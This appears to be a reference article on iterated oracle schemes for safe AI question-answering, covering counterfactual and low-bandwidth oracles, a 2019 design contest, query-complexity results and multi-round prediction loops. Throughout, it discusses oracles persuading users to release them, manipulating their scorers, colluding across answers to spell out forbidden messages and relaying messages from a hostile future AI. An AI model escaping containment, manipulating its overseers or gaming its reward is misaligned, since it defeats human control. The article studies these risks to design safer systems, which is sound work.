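# Iterated oracle schemes: using a sequence of AI answers to reach better questions and answers

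## What an oracle is, and why anyone would ask it more than once

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only through its answers to questions. An iterated oracle scheme puts several queries to one or more oracles and uses earlier answers to help determine later questions or how the oracles answer them. Each query and its answer make up a round. Researchers began to sketch such schemes in the late 2010s because the only oracles they could argue were safe were also badly limited, and a series of limited answers might be more useful than a single answer.

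People wanted an oracle before anyone proposed iterated schemes. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, bases its case on disagreement about values. Anyone who builds an autonomous AI has to give it values, and libertarians, communists and religious groups would each choose different ones. They could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately, which is a far shorter specification than a set of values. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, add that designers can build a question-answering system without any long-term goals.

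### Why a locked box is not enough

A capable oracle with goals of its own could use its answers to persuade, bribe or trick its users into giving it more control. The Oxford paper cites an informal test in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, played a boxed AI and other people played its gatekeepers. He persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five games, even though each gatekeeper would have earned $10 by keeping him in. Five games with $10 at stake prove little about a real installation, but a capable oracle might also be more persuasive than a human.

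An oracle can do harm of this kind even if escape is not one of its goals. Everitt and colleagues imagine a respected system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the system receives its reward for accuracy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) repeats the warning for current proposals, arguing that even an oracle that aims only to predict correctly changes the odds of what it predicts, because its users act on what they read.

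*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017), which most later work on iterated oracles builds on, starts from the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that maximises reward. The oracle must choose one output from o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and e. Output e is whatever message would eventually lead people to release the oracle. By assumption, release brings the highest possible reward, so the oracle picks e. This scenario is deliberately pessimistic, since nobody knows whether such a message exists, but a design that is safe in it should also be safe in milder cases. A designer must therefore either make e worthless to the oracle or remove it from the available outputs.

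### The counterfactual oracle

The crudest way to make e worthless is to switch the oracle off, with no reward, before anyone reads its answer. It then gains nothing by manipulating its readers. It also gains nothing by answering well, so the answers are useless. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle repairs this with a random event they call erasure, in which the answer stays hidden from people and serves only to score the oracle. One round goes like this:

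1. People ask for the value of some measurable quantity F, say a company's stock price in three months.
2. The oracle produces a number, o.
3. Usually there is no erasure. The operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read o.
4. Occasionally, with a small probability, erasure happens. Nobody ever reads o. An automated system waits three months, looks up the true price, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

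The time from the question to the moment of scoring is an episode. The reward for the episode is

R = I_E S(F, o)

where E is the erasure event, I_E equals 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it does not, F is the true value, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule: a formula that gives the highest expected score to a forecaster who reports its true expectation. The simplest example is the squared error with a minus sign in front, −(F − o)².

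The best answer follows in a few lines. The expected reward is the probability of erasure multiplied by the expected score given erasure:

E(R) = P(E) × E(S(F, o) | E)

The operators fix P(E), so the oracle can only affect the other factor, the expected score given erasure. Let m be E(F | E), the expected value of F given erasure. Under the squared-error rule, this score is −(m − o)² minus the variance of F. The variance does not depend on o, so the score is highest when o = m. The oracle cannot change m by writing something that moves the stock price. Nobody reads o when erasure happens, so E(F | E, o) is the same for every o. The oracle therefore does best by reporting E(F | E), the expectation of F if nobody reads the answer. Sending e earns nothing, because the reward is already zero whenever a person could read it.

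Squared error is one of many proper scoring rules. For any smooth, strictly convex function g (one that curves upwards everywhere), S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o) is also proper. Its expected value is the height, at the point m, of the straight line that touches g at o. This line lies below the curve except where it touches, so the expected score is highest when o = m.

Everitt and colleagues describe the same device as a coin flip between a read mode, where people see the answer and the reward is always zero, and a reward mode, where an automated scorer grades an answer that people never see. The oracle therefore has no way to influence the world when it has an incentive to do so. Armstrong and O'Rorke state the argument's one condition, which is that the oracle must not be able to manipulate the scorer.

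They also trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, company number i earned 26 − i. When the public saw the prediction, the company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero in erased episodes. Its error in published episodes could not reach zero, because the network learned the profits companies earn when nobody sees the prediction. For the first company, it would learn to predict 25, but publishing that number would produce a profit of 32.5.

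This design doesn't limit the length of an answer. The operators can ask many questions under a single erasure event by adding up the scores, and after any unerased round they can start another oracle at once. But they must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle's best answer would then describe a world where people read the second one's prediction, which removes the protection. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a variant in which erasure happens only inside the oracle's planning model, where people always see a blank screen. It needs no real erasures, but the learning system has to predict how people would react to a blank screen without ever having observed those reactions, and asking a second oracle still causes the same problem.

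### The low-bandwidth oracle

The other approach is to prevent the oracle from giving e as an answer. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a short list L, fixed in advance, which its operators believe contains nothing dangerous. At the extreme, the list is just "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the operators might estimate the length K of the shortest message that could do harm, and permit only messages shorter than K. Safety then depends entirely on that estimate, and Armstrong and O'Rorke give no method for making it.

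People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, and the reward comes afterwards. Suppose L is a list of companies and the question is which stock will do best over the next week. The operators read the answer, perhaps invest, and wait out the week. If r(o) is the rank of the chosen stock, the reward can be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

which gives 1 for the best stock and 0 for the worst. The judgement can also be subjective. To find a promising research project, Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest funding the one the oracle picks along with another drawn at random, then rewarding the oracle by how much better its pick turned out. Since people act on the answer, the oracle can still make a prediction come true by announcing it, but only one of the predictions on the list.

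This design depends on an episodic objective, a goal that concerns only the current episode's score. Many authors call a system with such a goal myopic. An oracle that valued its total reward over a hundred episodes could give a hundred answers, each harmless alone, that together spell out the message the list was meant to exclude. Several oracles running at once could divide such a message between them, which is the simplest case of collusion. So the 2017 paper already contains a rule for sequences, which is to break a large question into small ones and verify each answer before asking the next.

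### Erasure as the choice of training data

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) showed in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that this setup is close to how people ordinarily build AI systems. In supervised learning, a system produces an output, a program compares it with a correct label, and training adjusts the system to shrink the difference. In Dai's translation, erasure means that the current episode has become a training episode. The oracle's answer must not influence the label, so it stays in protected storage until scoring, though the people who make the label may see the question. The system keeps learning while in use, from randomly chosen episodes.

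The random draw also guards against a mismatch between the training data and the cases the system meets in use, a point Dai took from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers normally collect labelled data first and deploy the system afterwards, so the world can change in ways the data does not reflect. Christiano instead proposes deciding whether to label a case only after the system has dealt with it. If the system cannot predict the draw, the cases that count do not differ noticeably from those that do not, so good behaviour on the first has to carry over to the second.

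*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that the assumption that labels are independent of predictions fails when a stock-price predictor gets its labels from a market that has already traded on its predictions.

Dai did not think the translation settled whether the designs were safe, and called the 2017 paper's description of them as "both safe and useful" wrong or misleading. An oracle might predict that a hostile agent will take control of its training signal, and start giving answers that suit that agent. An only roughly accurate prediction of human behaviour might instead describe the behaviour of something with non-human values. Training might also fail to produce a system that pursues the intended objective, which is known as the inner alignment problem.

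In the discussion under Dai's post, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the scorer is a physical machine, so the oracle's output is never completely cut off from it. Dai first replied that a memory buffer and a simple distance measure leave little to attack. He then conceded that a system trained to be accurate and one trained to make the scorer report accuracy behave identically until the second has a chance to manipulate the scorer. Even the first might try to alter the label. The design needs a system that minimises its error while acting as if it had no influence on the label, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

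The episodic objective has the same weakness. A commenter named Ofer described a learning algorithm that scrambles a model's parameters whenever it fails an episode and leaves them alone when it succeeds. Each update depends on only one episode, but after a long enough run, the surviving model will be one that secures success in future episodes too. Ofer later withdrew the argument as it applied to commonly used learning algorithms, though he thought it might still hold for evolutionary ones. Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, thought the danger could arise in ordinary training as well, because a system that looks beyond its episode may be easier for training to find. Dai doubted this for gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network, because it should push against any far-sightedness that reduces current accuracy. They did not settle the question in the thread.

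In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe earlier oracle research as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They would rather train a predictor that never acquires a stake in the effects of its answers, by fitting it to a fixed body of data and keeping the results of deployment out of training. They prove that this is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous predictors are. They list requirements for turning raw text into suitable data but don't specify an algorithm for doing so.

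### What the restrictions cost

In the forum post *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) acknowledged that people can't ask his two oracle designs just any question, or clarify terms with them in a long discussion. A counterfactual oracle needs a question that a machine can score unaided. "Will this medical treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if people really would test the treatment if the oracle's answer were erased. A low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list of answers written beforehand, so somebody must already have thought of the right one. Choosing from a list of 1,024 conveys at most ten bits, about as much as ten yes-or-no answers.

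A counterfactual oracle describes a world where nobody saw its answer, which is not the world its reader lives in. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, considers this reason enough to give up the counterfactual reading, because anyone who asks knows they will read the answer, so where the outcome depends on their reaction, the answer "describes the wrong world". This is a serious problem for a forecast of profits but close to an advantage for warnings. As Holtman observes, people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, and an account of the disaster that would follow if nobody had been warned is what they need. On questions that no reader can influence, such as next month's earthquakes, the answer is the same in both worlds and the problem disappears.

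### The contest of 2019

Armstrong's post offered $1,000 for questions that would get the most safe and useful work from either design: $350 each for the best question to a counterfactual oracle and the best to a low-bandwidth oracle, and $300 for interesting ideas that did not quite work. To show how indirect the questions must be, he described a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The low-bandwidth oracle names a team, the funder supports it and a random rival, and a year later the oracle earns its reward if its team did better. With the counterfactual oracle, the funder commits to supporting two random teams for a year if an erasure happens, and asks the oracle which team it expects to outperform the others most consistently. In both cases, the oracle forecasts a judgement that people will make, or would have made, themselves.

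The rules favoured single queries. Each oracle was to run once per episode and receive its reward by the end, and anyone who wanted to use several oracles on one problem had to justify it. But when a reader asked whether Armstrong was interested in protocols that ask one question, wait for it to resolve and then ask another, he answered "Yes". Many entrants had already proposed such protocols. If each answer has to be short, or has to describe what people would have done anyway, the obvious remedy is to ask again using the previous answer.

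Armstrong (2020), in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, gave Dai the full $350 for counterfactual questions that use the oracle to speed up difficult human work, and also praised his "interesting iterated Oracle idea". Dai, for predicting crimes, and an entrant called William_S, for criticising plans, shared the low-bandwidth prize. Of the $300 for ideas that did not quite work, $250 went to people writing about chains of queries. Hubinger received $50 for a way to carry out amplification with oracles. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it up and putting the parts to an AI, and the AI is then trained to give the combined answer directly. Christiano received $50 for criticising that proposal. The largest share, $150, went to an entrant called cousin_it for objecting that oracles with overlapping prediction periods can relay a message back from further in the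 future than any one of them predicts, and that a hostile future AI might write the message.

The contest entries contain five forms of iteration. In the simplest, people ask one short question after another and use each answer to narrow the next question. In one of Dai's entries, the oracle repeatedly predicts human work. For example, it predicts a coming political debate, the candidate prepares with the predicted transcript, and the oracle predicts the debate again. Hubinger's proposal uses nested queries, which are questions asked while producing or scoring the answer to another question. Another of Dai's entries uses a loop to choose actions: the oracle predicts what a committee would recommend doing next, somebody does it, and the cycle repeats. In the fifth form, oracles vet other oracles. For instance, people might give a weaker but better-tested oracle the plans of a stronger one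 and ask it for an input that would make the stronger one misbehave.

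## What a sequence of short answers can find out

In the simplest of these forms, people ask one short question after another, and the number of possible answer sequences limits what they can find out. If they ask k questions and each answer comes from a list of m options, there are mᵏ possible sequences. People have nothing else to go on, so they can tell apart at most mᵏ cases. The limit is the same when each question depends on earlier answers, because those answers determine which question comes next.

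The funder in *Contest*, who has to choose among a million AI safety projects, therefore needs at least 20 yes-or-no answers, because 19 can separate only 524,288 projects, while 20 can separate 1,048,576. Two answers, each chosen from a list of 1,024, would also be enough. One entrant proposed asking what would kill them if they were likely to die within ten years (disease, accident, murder or something else), then repeating the question to "drill down". Five rounds with four options each could single out one cause in 1,024. But having enough possible answers doesn't give the oracle a reason to choose the right ones, and someone replied that the entry still had to state how long an episode lasted and how to calculate the outcome.

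The counting argument also doesn't require the funder to wait for one answer before choosing the next question. The funder could number the projects in binary and ask for all 20 digits of the best project's number at once. Waiting helps when several solutions exist, or when the oracle can answer only certain kinds of question.

### From yes-or-no answers to a full solution

Complexity theory, which studies how much work it takes to solve a problem, has a standard example. The task is to make this formula true by deciding whether each of three statements is true or false:

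(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

Let x₁ mean that Anna joins a team, x₂ that Ben joins and x₃ that Carl joins. At least one of Anna and Ben must join, Anna won't join without Carl, and Ben and Carl won't work together. Exactly two teams satisfy these rules: Ben alone, and Anna with Carl.

Suppose people decide in advance to ask whether there is a valid team without Anna, whether there is one without Ben, and whether there is one without Carl. The true answer is yes each time, but the answers are about different teams. A team that leaves out all three has nobody in it and breaks the first rule.

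Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 4*, sets out the usual remedy, which is to settle one variable at a time and build every earlier decision into the next question:

| Question | True answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a valid team? | Yes | Continue |
| 2. Is there one without Anna? | Yes | Leave Anna out |
| 3. Is there one without Anna or Ben? | No | Include Ben |
| 4. Is there one with Ben but without Anna or Carl? | Yes | Leave Carl out |

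The result is Ben alone, and anyone can check it against the three rules without trusting the oracle. A formula with n variables takes n + 1 questions, and by the counting bound no procedure can guarantee fewer. With three variables there are nine cases to separate, because any of the eight combinations might be the only solution, or there might be none. Three yes-or-no answers can separate at most eight.

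The final check catches every false yes. If the oracle falsely answers yes to question 3, people leave out both Anna and Ben, and no decision about Carl can then satisfy the first rule. But the check can miss a false no. If the oracle falsely answers no to question 1, the procedure stops with no team to check. If it falsely answers no to question 2, people include Anna, the remaining questions lead them to add Carl, and the team passes. The check catches a false no only when it leads to an invalid team, as it would at question 4, where people would put Ben and Carl together. So although the check guarantees that a solution works, the oracle can use false no answers to steer people to whichever valid solution it chooses.

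Christiano tried to remove this influence in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), a forum post about getting mathematical proofs from a hostile AI. The AI sends any proof it finds to an automatic filter, and people learn only whether a valid proof arrived. The AI cannot fool the filter with an invalid proof, and people destroy it if no valid proof arrives, so it should never withhold one. A fresh AI handles each question. Extracting a proof one bit at a time takes about two questions per bit, but Christiano estimated that a cleverer method could extract a proof a trillion bits long with about 80 questions.

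A commenter objected that so few answers could not identify one proof among so many. Christiano replied that the yes-or-no answers would only narrow down the possible proofs. One search finds the length of the proof, and another finds how many random constraints, each ruling out about half of the remaining proofs, are needed to leave just one. The last AI then sends the whole proof, since no other message can pass the filter. After readers argued that the separate AIs might coordinate without any contact, he later added that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

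Bun extends the bit-by-bit procedure from logic puzzles to every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, provided the oracle can tell whether a partial solution has a valid completion. Simpler yes-or-no questions may not be enough. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, gives the example of factoring. A computer can quickly tell whether a number has any factors besides 1 and itself, but that test does not provide a fast way to find them. Knowing that 91 has such factors does not reveal that they are 7 and 13. An oracle that can tell whether a number has a factor in a given range makes them quick to find. For 91, the oracle answers no for 2 to 5, yes for 6 to 7, and no for 6 alone, so 7 is a factor.

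### What it is worth to wait for an answer

Questions are adaptive if they may depend on earlier answers. Another of Hadzilacos's examples shows why this helps. A salesman wants the cheapest tour of a set of cities, and the oracle can say whether any tour costs at most b dollars. Suppose the cheapest tour costs a whole number of dollars from 1 to 8. To find that cost with questions fixed in advance, he has to ask about every b from 1 to 7. With adaptive questions, he can start with b = 4, rule out half the range, and finish after three questions. If there are about a million possible costs, he needs 20 adaptive questions or about a million fixed ones.

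Seven and three are an instance of a general rule. A procedure with k yes-or-no questions has one possible opening question, two possible follow-ups, four possible questions after those, and so on, up to a total of

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1

People can write all of these beforehand, ask them together, and use only the answers on the path the procedure would have taken. This brute-force method works for any class of questions. *Hierarchical Unambiguity* also proves that, for some classes, no method that has to work with every oracle can use fewer questions.

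The exchange also works in reverse for NP, a large class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, naming Ben proves that a valid team exists. According to *Quantum Bounded Query Complexity*, k adaptive NP questions are exactly as powerful as 2ᵏ − 1 fixed ones for reaching a yes-or-no conclusion.

*Oracle complexity classes and local measurements on physical Hamiltonians* (Gharibian, Piddock and Yirka, 2019) sketches how a few adaptive questions can replace many fixed ones. Suppose a program would ask seven NP questions at once and compute a final yes or no from the answers. Three questions are enough to find how many of the seven answers are yes, starting with "Are at least four of them yes?" and halving the range each time. Each of these is itself an NP question. For example, proofs for four of the original questions together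 prove that at least four answers are yes. Suppose the count is five. The fourth question is then whether five of the seven have proofs such that the program, given yes for those five and no for the other two, ends with yes. Since exactly five answers are yes, any five questions with proofs must account for all of them, so the other two answers must be no and need no separate proof. *Quantum Bounded Query Complexity* describes a way to save one of the four questions, by replacing the original seven with another seven for which it matters only whether the number of yeses is odd or even.

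The same idea leads to a well-known equality for large problems:

P^NP[log] = P^||NP

P stands for the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. On the left, the computer may also ask adaptive NP questions, but only about as many as the logarithm of that size. On the right, it may ask far more, up to a fixed power of the size, but must ask them all at once. Both versions can solve the same problems. *Computational Complexity of Strong and Average Justified Representation* (2026) proves that adding one question that depends on the answers to the whole batch does not let the computer solve any more problems. If the computer can ask as many adaptive questions as it could ask in a batch, it can probably solve more. *On polynomially many queries to NP or QMA oracles* (2021) notes that adaptivity "appears crucial"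 in that comparison.

These theorems are about an imaginary oracle that answers at once and never makes a mistake. An AI oracle that picks stocks for the coming week needs a week before anyone can score its answer, so 20 adaptive rounds take 20 weeks. Fixing the questions in advance would save time, but people would have to know how they would respond to every possible answer. A program can simulate its own responses, but a researcher usually can't. Many questions that people would put to an AI are also too vague to have a right answer, so it may answer them differently each time. Some questions in a quantum version of NP have the same problem, so Gharibian and colleagues could not use the counting method there and proved the equality by another route.

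### A sequence that stops at the first erasure

Counterfactual oracles avoid most of the waiting, because nobody has to score an answer unless an erasure happens. An entrant in *Contest* called sandfort used this to get a long series of answers from low-bandwidth oracles. Each round works as follows:

1. The oracle picks an option o from a short list L.
2. Usually there is no erasure. People read o, add it to what they have learned, and start the next oracle.
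3. If an erasure happens, nobody reads o. People draw an option l from L at random, act on it, and measure the result, R(l). If l happens to be the same as o, the oracle receives R(l). Otherwise, it receives a fixed penalty. The series ends there.

In sandfort's version, the penalty is minus infinity. This would make every answer equally bad, since a mismatch is always possible when the list has more than one option. A finite penalty c solves the problem. Given an erasure, the expected reward for choosing o is

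(1/|L|) × E(R(o)) + (1 − 1/|L|) × c

where E(R(o)) is the expected result of acting on o. Only this term depends on the choice, so the oracle does best by naming the option with the highest expected result.

The entry gives the example of designing a better processor, with each oracle contributing a piece of advice. If an erasure happens, engineers build a processor from the advice so far and measure its performance. If no erasure happens, they end up with a complete guide.

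If each round has an erasure probability of p, people read all n answers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, they have an 82% chance of reading all the answers in a sequence of 20, and a 37% chance in a sequence of 100. Lowering p to 0.1% raises the chance for 100 answers to 90%. Twenty answers, each chosen from a list of 1,024, can convey 200 bits, so people usually get a long message without scoring any of the answers. That message may be dangerous even if each short answer is harmless on its own.

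Rare erasures are a problem if the oracle has to learn from its rewards. It learns how good its choice was only when an erasure happens and the random draw matches its answer. With p = 1% and 1,024 options, this happens about once in 102,400 rounds.

The scoring rule also favours quick gains. An oracle in the series earns a reward only if the series stops at its own round, so it does best by giving advice that works without further advice from oracles. Suppose a small adjustment would make the processor 5% faster immediately, while a new material would double its speed, but only after a later change of layout. The oracle recommends the adjustment, and the series may never reach the better design. The engineers could reduce this problem by committing to spend some time after an erasure improving the design without oracles before they score it.

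### Asking the oracle what to ask

In the schemes described so far, people choose the questions. One contest entrant proposed letting the oracle do that as well, by asking it for an ordered list of the questions people should ask it. The entrant argued that only the oracle has access to its own knowledge, so it can best identify what people would find useful.

*The Paradox of the Question* (Markosian, 1997) describes an angel who offers a conference of philosophers a truthful answer to one question. They ask for the best question they could ask, together with its answer. The angel replies that the best question is the one they have just asked, and that its answer is the one he is giving. The philosophers had considered asking only for the best question, but they didn't expect another visit when they could ask it. An iterated scheme lets people get the question in one round and the answer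 in the next.

The answer may still be useless. In *The Paradox of the Question*, Wasserman and Whitcomb (2011) imagine asking an angel for all truths, with the most beneficial first. The angel could truthfully but unhelpfully reply "the sequence of all truths, with the most beneficial first". They propose wording the question so that a reply is true only if hearing it does people as much good as possible. With an AI oracle, people could try to get the same effect by rewarding replies that turn out to be useful. But as someone pointed out in reply, the contest entry gave a low-bandwidth oracle no options to choose from and a counterfactual oracle no way to earn a reward.

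Another commenter objected that a hostile oracle could use the list to make people more vulnerable to its later answers. Designers rely on an episodic objective to rule out such planning, but a ranked list would let the oracle carry influence from one episode into the next. Christiano observed elsewhere in the thread that some of this influence exists in any adaptive sequence, since an oracle's behaviour on one question affects the next, and that an oracle with concerns beyond the current question is a problem in any case. But a free-form list gives the oracle much more influence, because it writes the questions itself, whereas in the team puzzle each answer only selects between follow-up questions that people have already worked out.

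William_S's entry restricts the oracle much more. People list possible lines of thought about a plan for building a safe AI, such as open questions and ways the plan might fail. The oracle picks one, and people score its pick against a random one, as the funder did with research teams. They spend a fixed period thinking about both lines and judge which was more useful, giving great weight to any fatal problem that everyone had missed.

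If the oracle's choice is the r-th most useful of n lines, it beats a random other line with probability (n − r)/(n − 1). This is the same as the reward by rank in Armstrong and O'Rorke's stock-picking example, but the random pick saves a lot of work because people have to explore only two options rather than rank them all. With 32 lines, the oracle's choice conveys at most five bits. The best line always wins, the second best wins 97% of the time, and one from the middle wins about half the time.

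People might think harder about a line of thought if they know that the oracle picked it. Another contest entry, for finding overlooked forum comments, has judges rate the oracle's pick alongside random ones without knowing which is which, and that would work here too. Making sure that the judges reward the right thing is harder. In a similar proposal, the oracle picks a paragraph from a technical text, and researchers spend perhaps three months on it before rating their progress. Its author admitted that this would reward "apparent insight rather than actual insight", and someone replied that the problem would remain until people could measure actual insight. If people repeat the procedure, basing each new list on what they think they have learned, a line of thought that only seemed useful will also affect the next round's options.

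## Predicting human work, using it, and predicting again

When an oracle can only choose from a list, people still have to do the work that turns its choice into a result. A counterfactual oracle can take over some of that work, because its answers can be long. People ask it to predict what they would produce over the next year if they never saw its answer. Reading the prediction gives them a year's work in a few days, and they can then ask again from a better starting point.

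### Next year's best posts

One of Dai's entries in *Contest* asks a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, during some future period. If an erasure happens, the forum carries on as usual, and at the end of the period an automated system rewards the oracle according to how closely its predictions resemble the posts that readers rated highest. Dai thought this might significantly speed up safety research and still be safe, since people would see only the kind of posts they would have written themselves.

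The system would need a machine-learning model to compare texts, and Dai warned that the oracle might write something that exploits a flaw in that model. In that case, he would use a simpler measure of similarity. But even a secure measure can reward the wrong text. Suppose researchers are equally likely to solve a problem by method A or by method B. A paper on the method they actually use gets a similarity score of 1, one on the other method gets 0.2, and a muddled paper that mixes the two gets 0.7 either way. Predicting A or B earns 0.6 on average, so the oracle scores higher by writing the muddled paper, which no researcher would have written. One possible solution is to ask the oracle for probabilities for whole texts, score those with a proper scoring rule, and draw one text at random according to those probabilities.

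The oracle also has no reason to predict an event that would stop people from scoring it, such as a disaster that destroys the oracle or its scoring system, because the event would cancel its reward. Dai made this point about "Plagiarize the future", a broader entry in which the oracle predicts articles from any newspaper, journal or website. People could use the articles to advance a field, make money or prepare for disasters, but a year of calm predicted headlines might give them a false sense of security.

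People must still be ready to do the predicted work after an erasure. One entrant's question, about what they would think of a problem after ten years, would require ten years of work. A commenter gave a less demanding example, in which an expert would write the best possible essay on the importance of coffee and the oracle would be rewarded for matching it. The commenter added that this "only gives you human levels of performance". That is true of a single round, but a second round can go beyond what the same people would have achieved in the time, because they begin it with the results of the first.

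### Preparing for a debate

Dai's "Debate prep" entry repeats the prediction:

1. The oracle predicts a coming debate, as video, audio or a transcript.
2. Unless an erasure happens, the candidate studies the prediction and uses it to prepare.
3. The oracle predicts the same debate again, now with a better-prepared candidate.
4. The rounds continue until the candidate consistently wins or an erasure happens.

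Suppose the opponent wins the first predicted debate by attacking the candidate's tax plan. The candidate works out a reply. In the second prediction the reply succeeds, so the opponent turns to the candidate's voting record and wins on that. The candidate prepares for this too, and wins the third predicted debate. In every prediction, the opponent hears the candidate's replies for the first time.

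Each answer describes a different world. If aₖ is the k-th answer, then

aₙ = the predicted outcome, given that people read a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ and never read aₙ

The series ends at the first erasure, and the automated system scores only the answer from that round. The second transcript therefore shows a candidate who has studied the first transcript but not the second.

In the real debate, the candidate will have read the last prediction, which the candidate in that prediction had not. The loop can stop at a predicted win because the candidate then has little reason to change the plan, so the real debate should go much as predicted. After a predicted defeat, the candidate changes the plan and the prediction goes out of date. Dai asked for consistent wins, which makes sense because a transcript shows only one way the debate could go. The candidate can check whether a win was luck by asking for another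 prediction without changing the preparation.

This approach could fail if the opponent also has an oracle. Each side might then have a reply to whatever the other had prepared, and the rounds could continue until the night of the debate without either side finding a plan that reliably wins.

### Three rounds of research

All the predicted debates take place on the same evening, so each round leaves the candidate less time to prepare. Research usually has no such deadline, so people can ask for the coming year's work in every round, and each predicted year builds on what the earlier ones produced.

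Suppose a team wants a new alloy for jet engines. It needs 8 months to build a computer model of how alloys crack, 10 months to search for a good alloy with the model, and 18 months to test whether samples last in a furnace. The team asks an AI what the team's own report will contain in a year, spends two weeks reading the answer, and asks again.

| Round | What the team has at the start | What the predicted team does in its year |
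|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | Builds the model in 8 months and searches for 4 |
| 2 | The model and the first part of the search | Finishes the search in 6 months and tests samples for 6 |
| 3 | The chosen alloy and a prediction of the first 6 months of testing | Starts the test again and runs it for 12 months |

The gains compound through the first two rounds. After four weeks of reading, the team has a design that would otherwise have taken 18 months. The gains stop at the furnace test. The round 2 samples spent six months in the furnace only in the predicted world, and the team receives only a text about them. In round 3, the predicted team therefore has to restart the test with new samples, and its year ends six months before the test does. The same happens in every later round. An 18-month episode would be long enough to finish the test, but the team would have to do 18 months of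 real work after an erasure.

Skills don't carry over any better than samples do. The predicted researcher might spend the year learning to cast the alloy, but the real researcher has only read a report about casting.

Reading time limits how fast the team can go. If it needs two weeks to absorb each report, it can gain at most 26 years of work in a calendar year, and fewer once the reports become harder to follow. The team could ask the next question immediately and leave the reading to its predicted self, who would spend two weeks of the predicted year on it. Each round would then take only as long as the oracle needs to answer, but nobody would check any of the reports until the series was over.

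The scheme is also limited by the ideas the team could have. If the problem needs an idea that none of its members would ever have, the oracle predicts another year without it in each round, even if the oracle could have found the idea immediately, because it uses its intelligence to work out what the team would write. When a predicted year brings no progress, the next round starts from the same point as the last.

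### A message from next week

In these schemes, people decide in advance which future work they want to see, but the contest entrant cousin_it left that decision to the people in the future. People promise that if the oracle's answer stays hidden, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message, which could contain lottery numbers, scientific papers, the locations of disasters, or anything else within the size limit. Lottery numbers suit the scheme well because buying a ticket does not change the draw, whereas a tip about a share price would lose value as people acted on it.

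Another entry lets the oracle choose when a message arrives. In the simplest version, the only possible message is an alert. People fix the length of the episode, and the oracle picks a time t at which a machine will deliver the alert. If an erasure happens, no alert comes, and at the end of the episode people enter the time when they wish it had come. Under the squared-error rule, the oracle does best by choosing the average of the times people might enter. People don't find out about an erasure until the episode ends, so everything up to time t happens just as it would have in the world the oracle predicted.

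A research team could use the alert to stop a five-year programme once further results would be worthless or dangerous. The team would keep what it had learned by then, whereas a warning on the first day might have prevented the useful work as well. Investors could combine the alert with a counterfactual forecast of share prices. They would then know when their own trades had made the rest of the forecast too inaccurate to use.

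cousin_it also described how to reach further ahead than any single oracle can predict. The method is a message relay, in which one oracle's message contains another's. Suppose each oracle predicts seven days ahead and people can start a new one every six days:

1. On day 0, people ask the first oracle for the message they will write on day 7 if its answer stays hidden.
2. In the world it predicts, they ask a second oracle on day 6. They will probably be able to read its answer, a prediction of the message they would write on day 13.
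3. They copy that answer into their own message on day 7, so the first oracle's prediction includes news from day 13.
4. The message from day 13 can in turn include one from day 19, and so on.

Each further oracle adds six days, so a chain of 61 reaches day 367. The relay requires people to consult a second oracle after the first one's answer has been erased, which Armstrong and O'Rorke forbid. It needs only one real question, which people ask the first oracle on day 0. The other 60 questions occur in the future that this oracle predicts, provided people really would ask them.

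The message from day 367 comes from a world in which all 61 answers stayed hidden. That is extremely unlikely, but it doesn't make the message harder to score, because each oracle in the chain has to assume only one more erasure than the people asking it have already seen.

Research can accumulate along the chain too. The last message can draw on 367 days of work, and at each of the 60 earlier links, people have one day to build on the message they receive before passing it back. The total is 427 days, or 61 weeks. The team would get the same amount of work from 61 rounds of predicting one week's work and reading the result, but the relay delivers it in a single answer. Even so, cousin_it called the relay a bad idea because a hostile AI anywhere along the chain could write the message instead.

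### Language models as predictors of research

In 2022 and 2023, researchers applied the same idea to language models, which learn to predict how a document continues from the beginning given in a prompt. The forum post *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) considers using this to simulate a superhuman alignment researcher and read what they write. Weaker models could criticise proposals or expand drafts. The post argues that such a model may be safer than one that pursues a goal, because it ranks outcomes by how likely they are. For example, if the prompt calls for a lot of paperclips, the model describes someone buying them from a shop.

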